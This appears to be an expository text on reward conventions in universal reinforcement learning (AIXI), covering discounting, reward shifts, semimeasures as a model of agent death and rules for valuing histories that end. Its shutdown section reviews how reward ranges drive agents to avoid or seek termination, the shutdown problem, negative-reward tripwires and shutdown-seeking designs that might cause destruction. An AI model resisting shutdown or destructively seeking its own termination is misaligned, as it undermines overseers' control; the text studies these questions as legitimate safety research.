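Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, but with discounting, each discount rate would have given a different one. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per step with one that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 steps and then gets 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. Under geometric discounting, the explorer has the higher value only if $0.2 + 0.8\gamma^{80} > 0.9$, so $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.998.

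No fixed rate suits every task. Legg and Hutter point out that a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* makes the same complaint, calling geometric discounting "no real solution" because it brings in an effective horizon. Weights such as $1/t^2$ avoid a fixed horizon, and Legg and Hutter considered them. They then noticed that discounting does two jobs: it keeps the sum finite, and it sets the agent's preference between early and late rewards. They gave both jobs to the environment by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then simply its expected total:

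$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\!\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r_k\right] \le 1.$$

In one example, the agent earns $2^{-k}$ at step $k$ if its latest action differs from the one before. This is the same as earning 1 each time and discounting with $\gamma = 1/2$. More generally, the same conversion works for any problem with rewards $r_k$ from 0 to 1 and computable rational weights $\gamma_k$ whose total $\Gamma_1$ is also rational. If the environment gives $\gamma_k r_k / \Gamma_1$ instead of $r_k$, the total reward is at most 1 and its expected value equals the old normalised value. The convention therefore covers many discounted problems, each with its own time preference built into the rewards.

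A limit on total reward excludes any environment that gives the same positive reward forever, however small. Legg and Hutter anticipated the objection that the real universe need not have such a limit. They replied that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the world and assign rewards, and that the limit would belong to this system. They included the goal system in the environment for simplicity.

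The limit on total reward is hard to combine with a finite set of rewards. Legg and Hutter assume finitely many percepts, but their example needs infinitely many rewards (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). If the set of rewards were finite and its smallest positive member were 0.01, an environment could give a positive reward at most 100 times before reaching the limit. Alexander and Hutter avoid this problem by restricting only the expected total, which must exist and lie between −1 and 1 for every agent. An environment can then give a reward of 1 with probability $2^{-k}$ at step $k$.

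Without discounting, an optimal policy may also fail to exist. Suppose a button works only once, and pressing it at step $k$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1 - 2^{-k}$. The total never exceeds 1 and all the sets are finite, but waiting one more step always improves the odds, and waiting forever yields no reward. Legg and Hutter write the upper limit on intelligence as a maximum, which AIXI attains, but their restriction on totals does not by itself guarantee that a maximum exists.

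### Rescaling rewards

If values are discounted, the choice of range is harmless in a precise sense. Let $\nu$ be an environment that is a proper probability measure, and replace every reward $r$ by $r' = cr + d$ with $c > 0$. The agent now sees different percepts, but it can recover the old rewards as $(r' - d)/c$. Every policy $\pi$ therefore has a counterpart $\pi'$ that takes the actions which $\pi$ would have taken after the original history. Corresponding histories have the same probability, so the new value is

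$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k (c\, r_k + d) \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right] = c\, V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) + \frac{d}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k = c\, V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) + d.$$

The first equality holds because a percept is certain to arrive at every step, so the agent always receives the constant $d$. The second holds because the weights from step $t$ onwards add up to $\Gamma_t$. The new values of two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ differ by $c\,(V^{\pi_1}_\nu - V^{\pi_2}_\nu)$, which has the same sign as the old difference, so no preference changes.

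In the two-step motor example, the best plan that starts slow has a value of 0.8 and the best that starts fast has 0.7. Replacing $r$ by $2r - 1$ moves the rewards from the range $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ and changes these values to 0.6 and 0.4, so AIμ still starts slow.

In their paper on computability, Leike and Hutter mistakenly state that rescaling leaves optimal policies unchanged for any real $c$ and $d$. This is true only for positive $c$, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states a year later. If $c = 0$, every reward becomes $d$ and every policy is optimal. A negative $c$ reverses all preferences. With $c = -1$ and $d = 0$, the motor's operator tries to collect as little of the original reward as possible. It runs the motor fast first, then slow if the gauge reads cool and fast if it reads hot, the opposite of AIμ's choice in every case.

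The proof also works without dividing by $\Gamma_t$, since the added constant is then $d\,\Gamma_t$ instead of $d$ and is still the same for every policy. But it requires all policies to collect $d$ with the same total weight. Martin and colleagues showed that the result fails for semimeasures, in which the percepts may stop sooner under one policy than under another.

### Two ways to turn rewards into punishments

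With a limit on totals, the result fails even for proper measures. Alexander and Hutter compare two ways to turn rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments between −1 and 0: either subtracting 1 from every reward or changing its sign.

| Original reward | After subtracting 1 | After changing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward keeps their order, and with discounting AIμ would behave as before. Without discounting, the subtraction lowers the expected total after $n$ steps by $n$. The original totals converge, so the new ones fall towards $-\infty$ whatever the policy, and no admissible environment remains admissible. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 from then on has a total of 1. After the subtraction, it gives 0 once and then −1 forever.

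The change lowers both policies' totals by the same $n$ after $n$ steps, so the difference between them stays the same at every finite step. One could still rank policies by comparing their totals step by step, but this would be a new definition of preference. Another remedy is to subtract amounts that have a finite sum. Subtracting $2^{-k}$ at step $k$, for example, lowers every total by exactly 1 and preserves all preferences, but some individual rewards may stay positive, and the set of rewards may become infinite.

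Changing the sign reverses AIμ's preferences but keeps every admissible environment admissible. Alexander and Hutter prove this by giving each agent and environment a dual, in which every reward $r$ becomes $-r$. The dual $\bar\pi$ of an agent $\pi$ acts as $\pi$ would if each reward in the history had the opposite sign. When $\pi$ meets the dual environment $\bar\mu$, each history is exactly as likely as its mirror image when $\bar\pi$ meets $\mu$. The expected totals are therefore opposite:

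$$V^{\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^{\bar\pi}_{\mu}.$$

If $\mu$ is admissible, the right side exists and lies between −1 and 1 for every agent, including $\bar\pi$. The left side therefore does too, so $\bar\mu$ is admissible. This argument works only if the set of rewards is symmetric around 0. Alexander and Hutter had extended the set from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ to make the space of environments as large as possible, and discovered the structure of duals only afterwards.

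### The conventions compared

Alexander and colleagues use the same limits on expected totals. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) restates Legg and Hutter's condition more loosely, requiring the sum of rewards to be finitely bounded.

| Convention | What it guarantees | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sets of actions and percepts, rewards from 0 to a maximum, finite lifetime, plain sum | Every policy has a value and an optimal policy exists | Hutter in 2003 |
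| Finite sets, rewards in $[0,1]$, weights with a finite sum, division by $\Gamma_t$ | Values stay in $[0,1]$ at every step and an optimal policy exists; for proper measures, rescaling with $c > 0$ changes no preference | *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*; Leike and Hutter on computability; Leike and Hutter on universal priors |
| Finite sets, weights with a finite sum, no division | The same preferences as with division, but later values shrink towards 0 | Wyeth and Hutter |
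| Average reward per step | No discount rate to choose, provided that the average exists | Hutter in 2006, for comparison with discounting |
| Rational rewards in $[0,1]$, no discounting, total at most 1 | Values lie in $[0,1]$ with no discount rate to choose | Legg and Hutter; a looser version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* |
| Finite set of rational rewards in $[-1,1]$, no discounting, expected total in $[-1,1]$ for every agent | Every policy has a value; if the set contains $-r$ for every $r$, changing all signs keeps environments admissible | Alexander and Hutter; Alexander and colleagues |

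## Why can shifting all rewards change what the agent does?

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change AIμ's choices as long as a percept is certain to arrive at every step. AIXI's universal mixture does not guarantee this, because some of its programs stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They show that an agent that avoids death when rewards are positive may seek it when a shift makes them negative.

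### Measure loss as a state with reward 0

A policy chooses each action after the first in response to a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, the interaction stops. The probability that this happens at step $t$ is the measure loss $L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)$. This is a flexible model of death, since for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

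One could also model death as a state that the agent can never leave. General environments have histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues represent this state with a special percept $e^d = (o^d, r^d)$. Once the environment sends $e^d$, it sends it at every later step, whatever the agent does. The observation $o^d$ doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the reward $r^d$ determines how good or bad it is to die.

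Their Theorem 5 shows that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided that $r^d = 0$. The proof turns any environment $\mu$ into an environment $\mu'$ with a death state. As long as $e^d$ has not occurred in the history $h$,

$$\mu'(e \mid ha) = \mu(e \mid ha) \ \text{ for every ordinary percept } e, \qquad \mu'(e^d \mid ha) = L_\mu(ha).$$

Once the death percept $e^d$ occurs, it has probability 1 at every later step. It gets exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to 1, making $\mu'$ a proper measure.

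The expected reward at a future step $k$ is a sum over all percept sequences up to step $k$, with each sequence's reward at that step weighted by the sequence's probability. Sequences of ordinary percepts have the same probability in both environments. The only other sequences are those in $\mu'$ that contain $e^d$, and they all end in $e^d$, so their reward at step $k$ is 0. The two sums are therefore equal for every $k$, so $V^\pi_\mu(h) = V^\pi_{\mu'}(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$ of ordinary percepts.

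Wyeth and Hutter give a small example that they call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields a reward of 2, but each use has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, which add up to 1. An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 1 = 1.$$

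An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward of step $t$ only if it survives $t$ uses, which has probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \frac23.$$

The agent faces the same situation at every step until the interaction ends, so one of these two policies must be optimal, and AIμ takes action 1. In the version with a death state, action 2 has an equal chance of giving a reward of 2 or leading to a reward of 0 forever. The value is again 2/3.

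Martin and colleagues point out that an agent with a semimeasure for its world model therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although this number is not in its definition. Such an agent can take its own death into account without representing it explicitly. They also take the agreement between the two models as a sign that their results do not depend on how one formalises death. This support is limited, because the models agree only if $r^d$ is 0, and a death state with a reward of 1 or −1 would lead to different behaviour.

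### What a shift adds to each policy

Suppose that every reward $r$ becomes $cr + d$, with $c > 0$. The agent can collect the constant $d$ only at steps where a percept arrives. The relevant quantity is the discounted expected share of future steps at which this happens:

$$S^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k \, \Pr{}^\pi_\nu(\text{a percept arrives at step } k \mid h_{<t}).$$

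The new value follows in one line. The sum inside runs over all the percept sequences from step $t$ to step $k$, given the history and the policy's actions:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k \sum_{e_{t:k}} (c\,r_k + d)\, \nu^\pi(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t}) = c\,V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) + d\,S^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

Under a proper measure, $S$ is 1 for every policy, so the shift adds the same $d$ to every value. Under a semimeasure, $S$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and can differ between policies, so the shift can change their values by different amounts and reverse the ranking of two policies.

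In the perilous environment, $S$ is 1 for an agent that always takes action 1 and $\sum_t 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = 1/3$ for one that always takes action 2. Shifting the rewards by $d$ changes these values to $1 + d$ and $(2 + d)/3$. They are equal at $d = -1/2$, and AIμ prefers action 2 when $d$ is lower.

| Shift $d$ | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 | AIμ's choice |
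|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | action 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | action 1 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | action 2 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | action 2 |

The preference flips before any reward becomes negative. With $d = -1$, the rewards are 0 and 1, which is within the standard range, yet AIμ takes an action that has an even chance of ending the interaction, because surviving through action 1 is now worth nothing. Even when rewards are required to lie between 0 and 1, how an agent trades reward against survival therefore depends on where they lie within that range.

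More generally, suppose policy $\pi_1$ has both a higher value and a higher $S$ than policy $\pi_2$. They change places when

$$d < -c\,\frac{V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}}{S^{\pi_1} - S^{\pi_2}}.$$

In the example, the fraction is $(1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2$. If the policy with the higher value has the lower $S$, only a positive shift can reverse the preference. For instance, if action 2 gave a reward of 4, its value would be 4/3 and AIμ would accept the risk. Adding more than 1/2 to both rewards would make it switch to action 1. Between any two policies with different $S$, a large enough positive shift makes AIμ prefer the one that is more likely to keep receiving percepts, with likelihoods at different steps weighted by the discount, and a large enough negative shift makes it prefer the other. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ alone never changes a preference.

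The agent's choice can change because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 and, as Martin and colleagues write, "does not shift with the other rewards". If we first add the death percept to the perilous environment and then shift all three rewards, they become $1 + d$, $2 + d$ and $d$. The values are then $1 + d$ and $2/3 + d$, so AIμ takes action 1 whatever $d$ is. The order of the two operations matters because adding the death state after the shift sets the reward for death to 0 again instead of shifting it with the rest.

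Alexander and Hutter illustrate the effect with a slot machine that the player can quit, after which the payment is always 0. A player should never quit a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0 dollars. Subtracting a dollar from each of the first machine's payments turns it into the second.

### Avoiding and seeking certain termination

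Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about AIμ in situations where some action is certain to end the interaction (its measure loss is 1). Such an action has a value of 0, because no reward can follow it. For both theorems, they assume that after every history at least one action has a value other than 0, because otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

When rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction at once (Theorem 7). The theorem assumes that some action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, this value must be positive, so that action is better than termination, which has value 0.

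By Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and strictly negative and some action is certain to end the interaction at once, AIμ takes such an action. Its value is 0 because no rewards follow. Every other action has a value below 0, because it has some chance of producing a percept with a negative reward, and no later reward can make up for it.

The word "strictly" is necessary. Suppose an agent can work for a reward of −1, wait for a reward of 0, or stop, which ends the interaction. Waiting forever and stopping both have a value of 0, so AIμ may choose either and might never stop. Martin and colleagues introduce the theorem as a result about rewards shifted to the range $[-1, 0]$, but it does not hold if 0 is a possible reward.

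Neither theorem limits the risks that AIμ takes when termination is probable but not certain. If action 2 in the perilous environment gave a reward of 4, all rewards would be positive, but AIμ would still accept a 50% chance of termination at every step. With the original rewards shifted by −3, Theorem 8 does not apply because no action is certain to end the interaction. AIμ then takes action 2 every time, and its chance of still receiving percepts after ten steps is 1/1,024.

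By the same reasoning, if rewards can be positive or negative, AIμ takes an action that is certain to end the interaction only if no other action has a positive value. An agent with rewards between −1 and 1 may therefore accept a long run of punishments if a large enough reward follows, and may end the interaction when its prospects are bad enough.

Martin and colleagues conclude that, in a certain sense, the range of rewards determines how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards are in $[0, 1]$ and the best when they are in $[-1, 0]$. The formula $cV + dS$ shows that the drive for self-preservation can vary by degree.

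### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know the true chance of termination, so it has to rely on the measure loss of its mixture, $L_\xi$. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its measure loss is 0 after every history and action, and risky otherwise. By their Theorem 9, if the true environment $\mu$ is computable and safe, then $L_\xi(h_{<t}a_t)$ tends to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions the agent takes. This is because AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, which add up to 1.

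In a risky environment, AIXI's beliefs can move away from the truth. Let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be the environment that results from applying Solomonoff normalisation to $\mu$. It describes a world like $\mu$ in which the agent never dies. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of AIXI's beliefs in the two environments after $t$ steps:

$$\frac{w(\mu \mid h_{1:t})}{w(\mu_{\text{norm}} \mid h_{1:t})} = \frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}} \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - L_\mu(h_{<k}a_k)\bigr).$$

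Here $w_\mu$ and $w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}$ are the initial weights. Each factor is the probability under $\mu$ that the agent survives that step, so it is at most 1. Therefore, on any history, AIXI's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe one, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a step where death had positive probability under $\mu$ (Theorem 10).

Only the agent's death could count in favour of $\mu$, and a dead agent does not update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because the agent has to be alive to observe it.

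For example, suppose an agent considers only the perilous environment and its normalised version, in which action 2 yields 2 and carries no risk. If the agent assigns probability 0.7 to the perilous version, always taking action 2 has an expected value of $0.7 \cdot \tfrac23 + 0.3 \cdot 2 \approx 1.07$. This exceeds the value of 1 from action 1, so the agent takes action 2.

If the perilous version is true, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving each use of action 2. Each survival halves the odds in favour of that version, which start at 7 to 3. After five survivals they are 7 to 96, so the probability the agent assigns to the perilous version is about 0.07. It now estimates a 3.4% chance of termination the next time it takes action 2, when the true chance is still 50%. AIμ, which knows the environment, would have taken action 1 from the start.

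Shifting the rewards can prevent this. With $d = 1$, the rewards are 2 and 3. Always taking action 2 is then worth $0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 3 = 1.6$, compared with 2 for action 1, so the agent never takes the risk. In general, for $d > -1/2$, the agent tries action 2 only if its belief in the danger is below $3/(4 + 2d)$. This limit is 3/4 for the original rewards, 1/2 for $d = 1$ and 1/8 for $d = 10$. The convention for rewards thus affects which environments a learning agent will explore.

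Theorem 11 extends the result about safe environments to risky ones. If $\mu$ is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate $L_\xi(h_{<t}a_t)$ still tends to 0 with $\mu$-probability 1 for any sequence of actions. The proof bounds the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Every history is at least as probable under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ as under $\mu$, so the expected sum under $\mu$ is no larger than the one under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ by Solomonoff's convergence result. This last bound uses AIXI's particular weights, whereas the two preceding theorems also hold for other mixtures that include the relevant environments.

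The phrase "with $\mu$-probability 1" makes Theorem 11 weaker than it may appear. An agent that always takes action 2 in the perilous environment is certain to die eventually, so the theorem's claim about its beliefs in the limit is vacuous there. In environments where the agent may live forever, the true chances of termination along almost every endless history have a finite sum. They therefore shrink to 0, as AIXI's estimate does, so the estimate is right in the limit.

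Theorem 9 also applies to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which is itself a safe environment. Its histories are those of an agent in $\mu$ that happens to survive every time. Along almost all of them, AIXI's estimate of the chance of termination tends to 0, even if the true chance in $\mu$ stays at 1/2. An agent that survived through extraordinary luck would therefore become almost certain that it was never in danger.

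None of this means that AIXI comes to believe it is immortal. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and returns the same percept, while the other amounts to jumping off a cliff, which is certain to end the interaction. AIXI takes only the safe action. Its history then contains no dangerous steps, and a world with a deadly cliff predicts that history exactly as well as a world with a harmless one. The ratio of its beliefs in the two never changes, so AIXI may go on believing that a jump would kill it. It becomes certain that it will survive if it acts as it does, which says nothing about what would happen if it jumped. (Normalisation is undefined after the jump, since there is no probability left to rescale, so the comparison requires some other environment in which the jump is safe.)

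An agent whose belief in the perilous environment starts at 0.8 is in the same position. It values action 2 at only about 0.93, so it keeps taking action 1 and never revises its belief. The bolder agent's initial belief is only slightly different, but that agent either dies or grows more confident.

The same distinction determines how a shift affects AIXI in the long run. The share $S$ is the value a policy would have if every reward were 1. In a safe environment, on-policy value convergence therefore makes AIXI's estimate of $S$ for its own policy tend to 1, so a shift eventually adds $d$ to its estimate of that policy's value. For policies AIXI has not followed, the estimate of $S$ can stay well below 1. A positive shift then adds less to their estimated values, which gives AIXI a further reason not to try them.

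### Shutdown

Martin and colleagues relate their results to the shutdown problem, which is that an intelligent agent may resist being switched off because it could then no longer pursue its goals. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that disables an AI system once it becomes dangerous. Earlier tripwire proposals required designers to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around it. Negative rewards would require no such condition, because once the agent became competent enough to destroy itself, it would have an incentive to do so instead of improving itself further.

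Martin and colleagues also warn that an agent that wants to die is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to do so is a significant design challenge. They leave a full analysis of the shutdown problem outside the scope of their paper. Universal agents are incomputable, and they consider it naive to expect every agent that people actually build to behave like one.

How the agent destroys itself is a concern because a negative shift favors a low $S$, and $S$ depends only on whether percepts arrive. Pressing an off switch and blowing up the building lower $S$ equally if both end the interaction at the same step. Any preference for the off switch would have to come from the rewards received beforehand.

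*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea without semimeasures, proposing AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. Obstacles would prevent the system from shutting down until it had either done useful work or acquired a dangerous ability. For example, the designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open. A system trained to press a button might come to care about the button instead of the shutdown. The paper mentions the systematically negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible way to build the goal in more deeply.

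Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as the fallback if it cannot achieve that. He warns that such a system might blow up the world to shut itself down, or first launch other powerful systems to make sure it had succeeded. He thinks the idea needs further work before it holds any promise.

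### Is the missing probability a chance of death?

Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In a post about their paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth also says that interpreting measure loss as a chance of death lacks sufficient justification.

The interpretation is mathematically consistent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure that starts with a total probability of 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. The probability lost after a given sequence is the probability that the sequence ends there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes semimeasures as distributions over sequences that may stop.

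Wyeth and Hutter question whether AIXI's missing probability has anything to do with danger. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, but nobody included them as hypotheses about how an agent might die. The mixture can also be seen as a practical way to combine many predictors without assuming that any of them is true, in which case the missing probability shows only that some predictors have stopped predicting. Wyeth and Hutter note that the mixture might predict better if it redistributed this probability among the possible percepts, although there seems to be no canonical way to do so.

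Whether a robot's destruction produces measure loss depends on the program that models it. If a falling rock crushes the robot, one program might send no more percepts, which produces measure loss. Another might send a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever, as a dead sensor would, which produces none. Both programs make the same predictions up to the accident, so the robot can't tell from experience which is right, and their relative weights depend on the universal machine.

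By Theorem 5, the two programs give every policy the same value as long as the blank percept has a reward of 0. If all rewards are shifted by $d$, the blank percept has a reward of $d$, but silence still counts as 0. The shift could change how a robot responds to falling rocks if it gave most of its weight to the first program, but would not if it gave most of its weight to the second.

The formula $cV + dS$ follows from the definition of value alone, so it holds whether measure loss is interpreted as a chance of death or as ignorance. If it is a chance of death, the formula describes how much reward an agent will give up to stay alive. If it is ignorance, the agent in the perilous environment changes its choice because the definition gives a reward of 0 to every future that the agent's model fails to describe.

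## What is a history worth if the percepts stop?

The literature contains four rules for valuing a history that ends, one of which counts every missing percept as a reward of 0. All four agree when a percept is certain to arrive at every step. The choice matters for AIXI because the probabilities its mixture assigns to the next percept sum to less than 1. It also matters in the perilous environment, where action 1 safely gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. Always taking action 1 there is worth 1 under every rule, but always taking action 2 is worth 0, 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on the rule.

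### Keeping or forfeiting earlier rewards

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call the value used so far the recursive value, because it satisfies the Bellman equation even when probabilities add up to less than 1:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \left( \sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu^\pi(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t})\, r_k \right).$$

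Each reward counts with the probability that the history lasts long enough to deliver it. Hutter's 2005 book used a different definition, the iterative value:

$$W^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k \right) \nu^\pi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}).$$

Here every reward is weighted by the probability that the history lasts until the horizon $m$, in the limit as $m$ goes to infinity. A history that ends before the horizon contributes nothing, even if the agent received rewards along the way.

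In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 survives $m$ steps with probability $2^{-m}$. If it does, it has collected a discounted total of $2(1 - 2^{-m})$. The iterative value up to step $m$ is the product of the two.

| Horizon $m$ | Chance of surviving $m$ steps | Recursive value up to $m$ | Iterative value up to $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
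| 3 | 1/8 | 21/32 | 7/32 |
| limit | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Both rules favour action 1, but they can disagree. In an example by Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a small reward $\varepsilon$ and then 0 forever. An agent that maximises recursive value takes the first action, which gives more reward. An agent that maximises iterative value takes the second, however small $\varepsilon$ is, because iterative value omits the reward of 1 from the history that ends. Leike and Hutter conclude that maximising iterative value does not maximise expected reward.

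In an earlier paper, Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative definition came from minimax search, the standard way for a program to look ahead in a two-player game. The definition averages over chance where minimax considers the opponent's moves. This causes problems only when histories can end early. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI works the same way, since its rightmost sum includes only programs that print every percept up to step $m$.

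Leike and Hutter's description of the iterative value as one that "conditions on surviving forever" is only loosely true. Ordinary conditioning would divide by the probability of survival, so always taking action 2 would score close to 2 at long horizons. The iterative value omits this division, so it penalises risk more heavily than the recursive value does.

### Giving the missing probability to other percepts

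Solomonoff normalisation does divide, one step at a time:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e \mid ha) = \frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{1 - L_\nu(ha)}.$$

Normalising gives a proper measure, so the ordinary definition of value applies. In the perilous environment, normalising makes action 2 safe, so always taking it has value $\sum_t 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = 2$. If the missing probability is a chance of death, the agent ignores that risk.

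The rule is easier to defend if the missing probability comes only from programs that have stopped predicting. Wyeth and Hutter describe normalising a mixture as ignoring, at each step, the environments that make no prediction and rescaling the predictions of the rest. But normalising can still let an unlikely hypothesis determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.99 to an environment that stops producing percepts after a certain action, and 0.01 to one that gives a reward of 1 forever after that action. The action's recursive value is 0.01, but its normalised value is 1.

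Normalisation also has technical advantages. The normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor never gives a sequence less probability than the original does, so it predicts just as well. Leike and Hutter also show that normalisation can correct a mistake in agents that seek unpredictable percepts instead of rewards. Their example has two equally likely environments. Action α has a 0.1 probability of yielding a percept, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β has a 0.5 probability of yielding the percept 0 in either environment.

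The agent measures unpredictability by Shannon entropy, which adds up $-p \log_2 p$ over the possible percepts. Without normalisation, α scores $2 \cdot 0.05 \cdot \log_2 20 \approx 0.43$ and β scores 0.5. The agent therefore chooses β, which can never reveal the agent's environment. After normalisation, α scores 1 and β scores 0.

The formula can be undefined for a single environment, such as the one with the deadly cliff, but it is always defined for AIXI's mixture, because the mixture contains environments that give every percept a positive probability after every history.

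### Assuming the worst continuation

Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. To define an expected value on this view, they need probabilities for sets of infinite histories, such as "all histories with a total reward of at least 1.5", but a semimeasure directly gives only the probability of each finite beginning.

Their semimeasure extension theorem fills the gap with $P$, the one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences that corresponds to the semimeasure $\nu$. If $[x]$ is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with $x$, then

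$$\nu(x) = \sum_{y} P(xy) + P([x]),$$

where $y$ runs over all finite strings, including the empty one. Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the sequence stops exactly at $x$. The theorem then assigns a number to every measurable set $S$ of infinite sequences:

$$\nu(S) = P(S) + \sum_{x \,:\, [x] \subseteq S} P(x).$$

A stopped sequence counts towards $S$ only if every possible continuation lies in $S$. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a source of bits produces nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces endless fair coin flips. The set of sequences that start with 0 gets 1/4, and so does the set of sequences that start with 1. Their union gets 1 because it contains every infinite sequence, so the 1/2 probability of producing nothing counts towards it, though not towards either set alone.

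Ordinary expected values assume that probabilities add up, so Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. The expected value of a non-negative quantity $f$ is the area under the curve that shows, for each number $b$, the probability that $f$ is at least $b$. The Choquet integral uses $\nu$ in the same formula:

$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db.$$

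A second term in the full definition covers negative values. Wyeth and Hutter show that this integral equals an ordinary expected value under $P$ if each stopped sequence is assigned the lowest value that $f$ takes on any of its continuations. When $f$ is the discounted sum of rewards, a stopped sequence is valued as if the agent kept the rewards it had earned and then received the lowest permitted reward forever.

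For the perilous environment, they note that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is higher than the recursive value, but they give no figure. The following comparison is worked out from their definitions. The history stops after exactly $n$ rewards of 2 with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. By then the agent has collected $2(1 - 2^{-n})$, and the discount weights still to come add up to $2^{-n}$. If the permitted rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation pays 1 forever and adds $2^{-n}$, so the value is

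$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(n+1)} \left( 2 - 2 \cdot 2^{-n} + 2^{-n} \right) = 2 - \frac23 = \frac43.$$

If the permitted rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the worst continuation adds nothing:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(n+1)} \left( 2 - 2 \cdot 2^{-n} \right) = 2 - \frac43 = \frac23.$$

Always taking action 1 is worth 1 in both cases. The agent therefore prefers action 2 under the first list of permitted rewards and action 1 under the second, although the environment never gives a reward of 0. The worst continuation under the Choquet rule may be one that this environment could not produce. Here action 2 gives a reward of 2 whenever it gives one at all, but the rule still allows for a continuation in which the reward is 1 or 0.

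A general formula follows from the share $S$ of future steps at which a percept arrives, weighted by the discount. If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest permitted reward, the Choquet value is

$$V^\pi_\nu + r_{\min}\,(1 - S^\pi_\nu).$$

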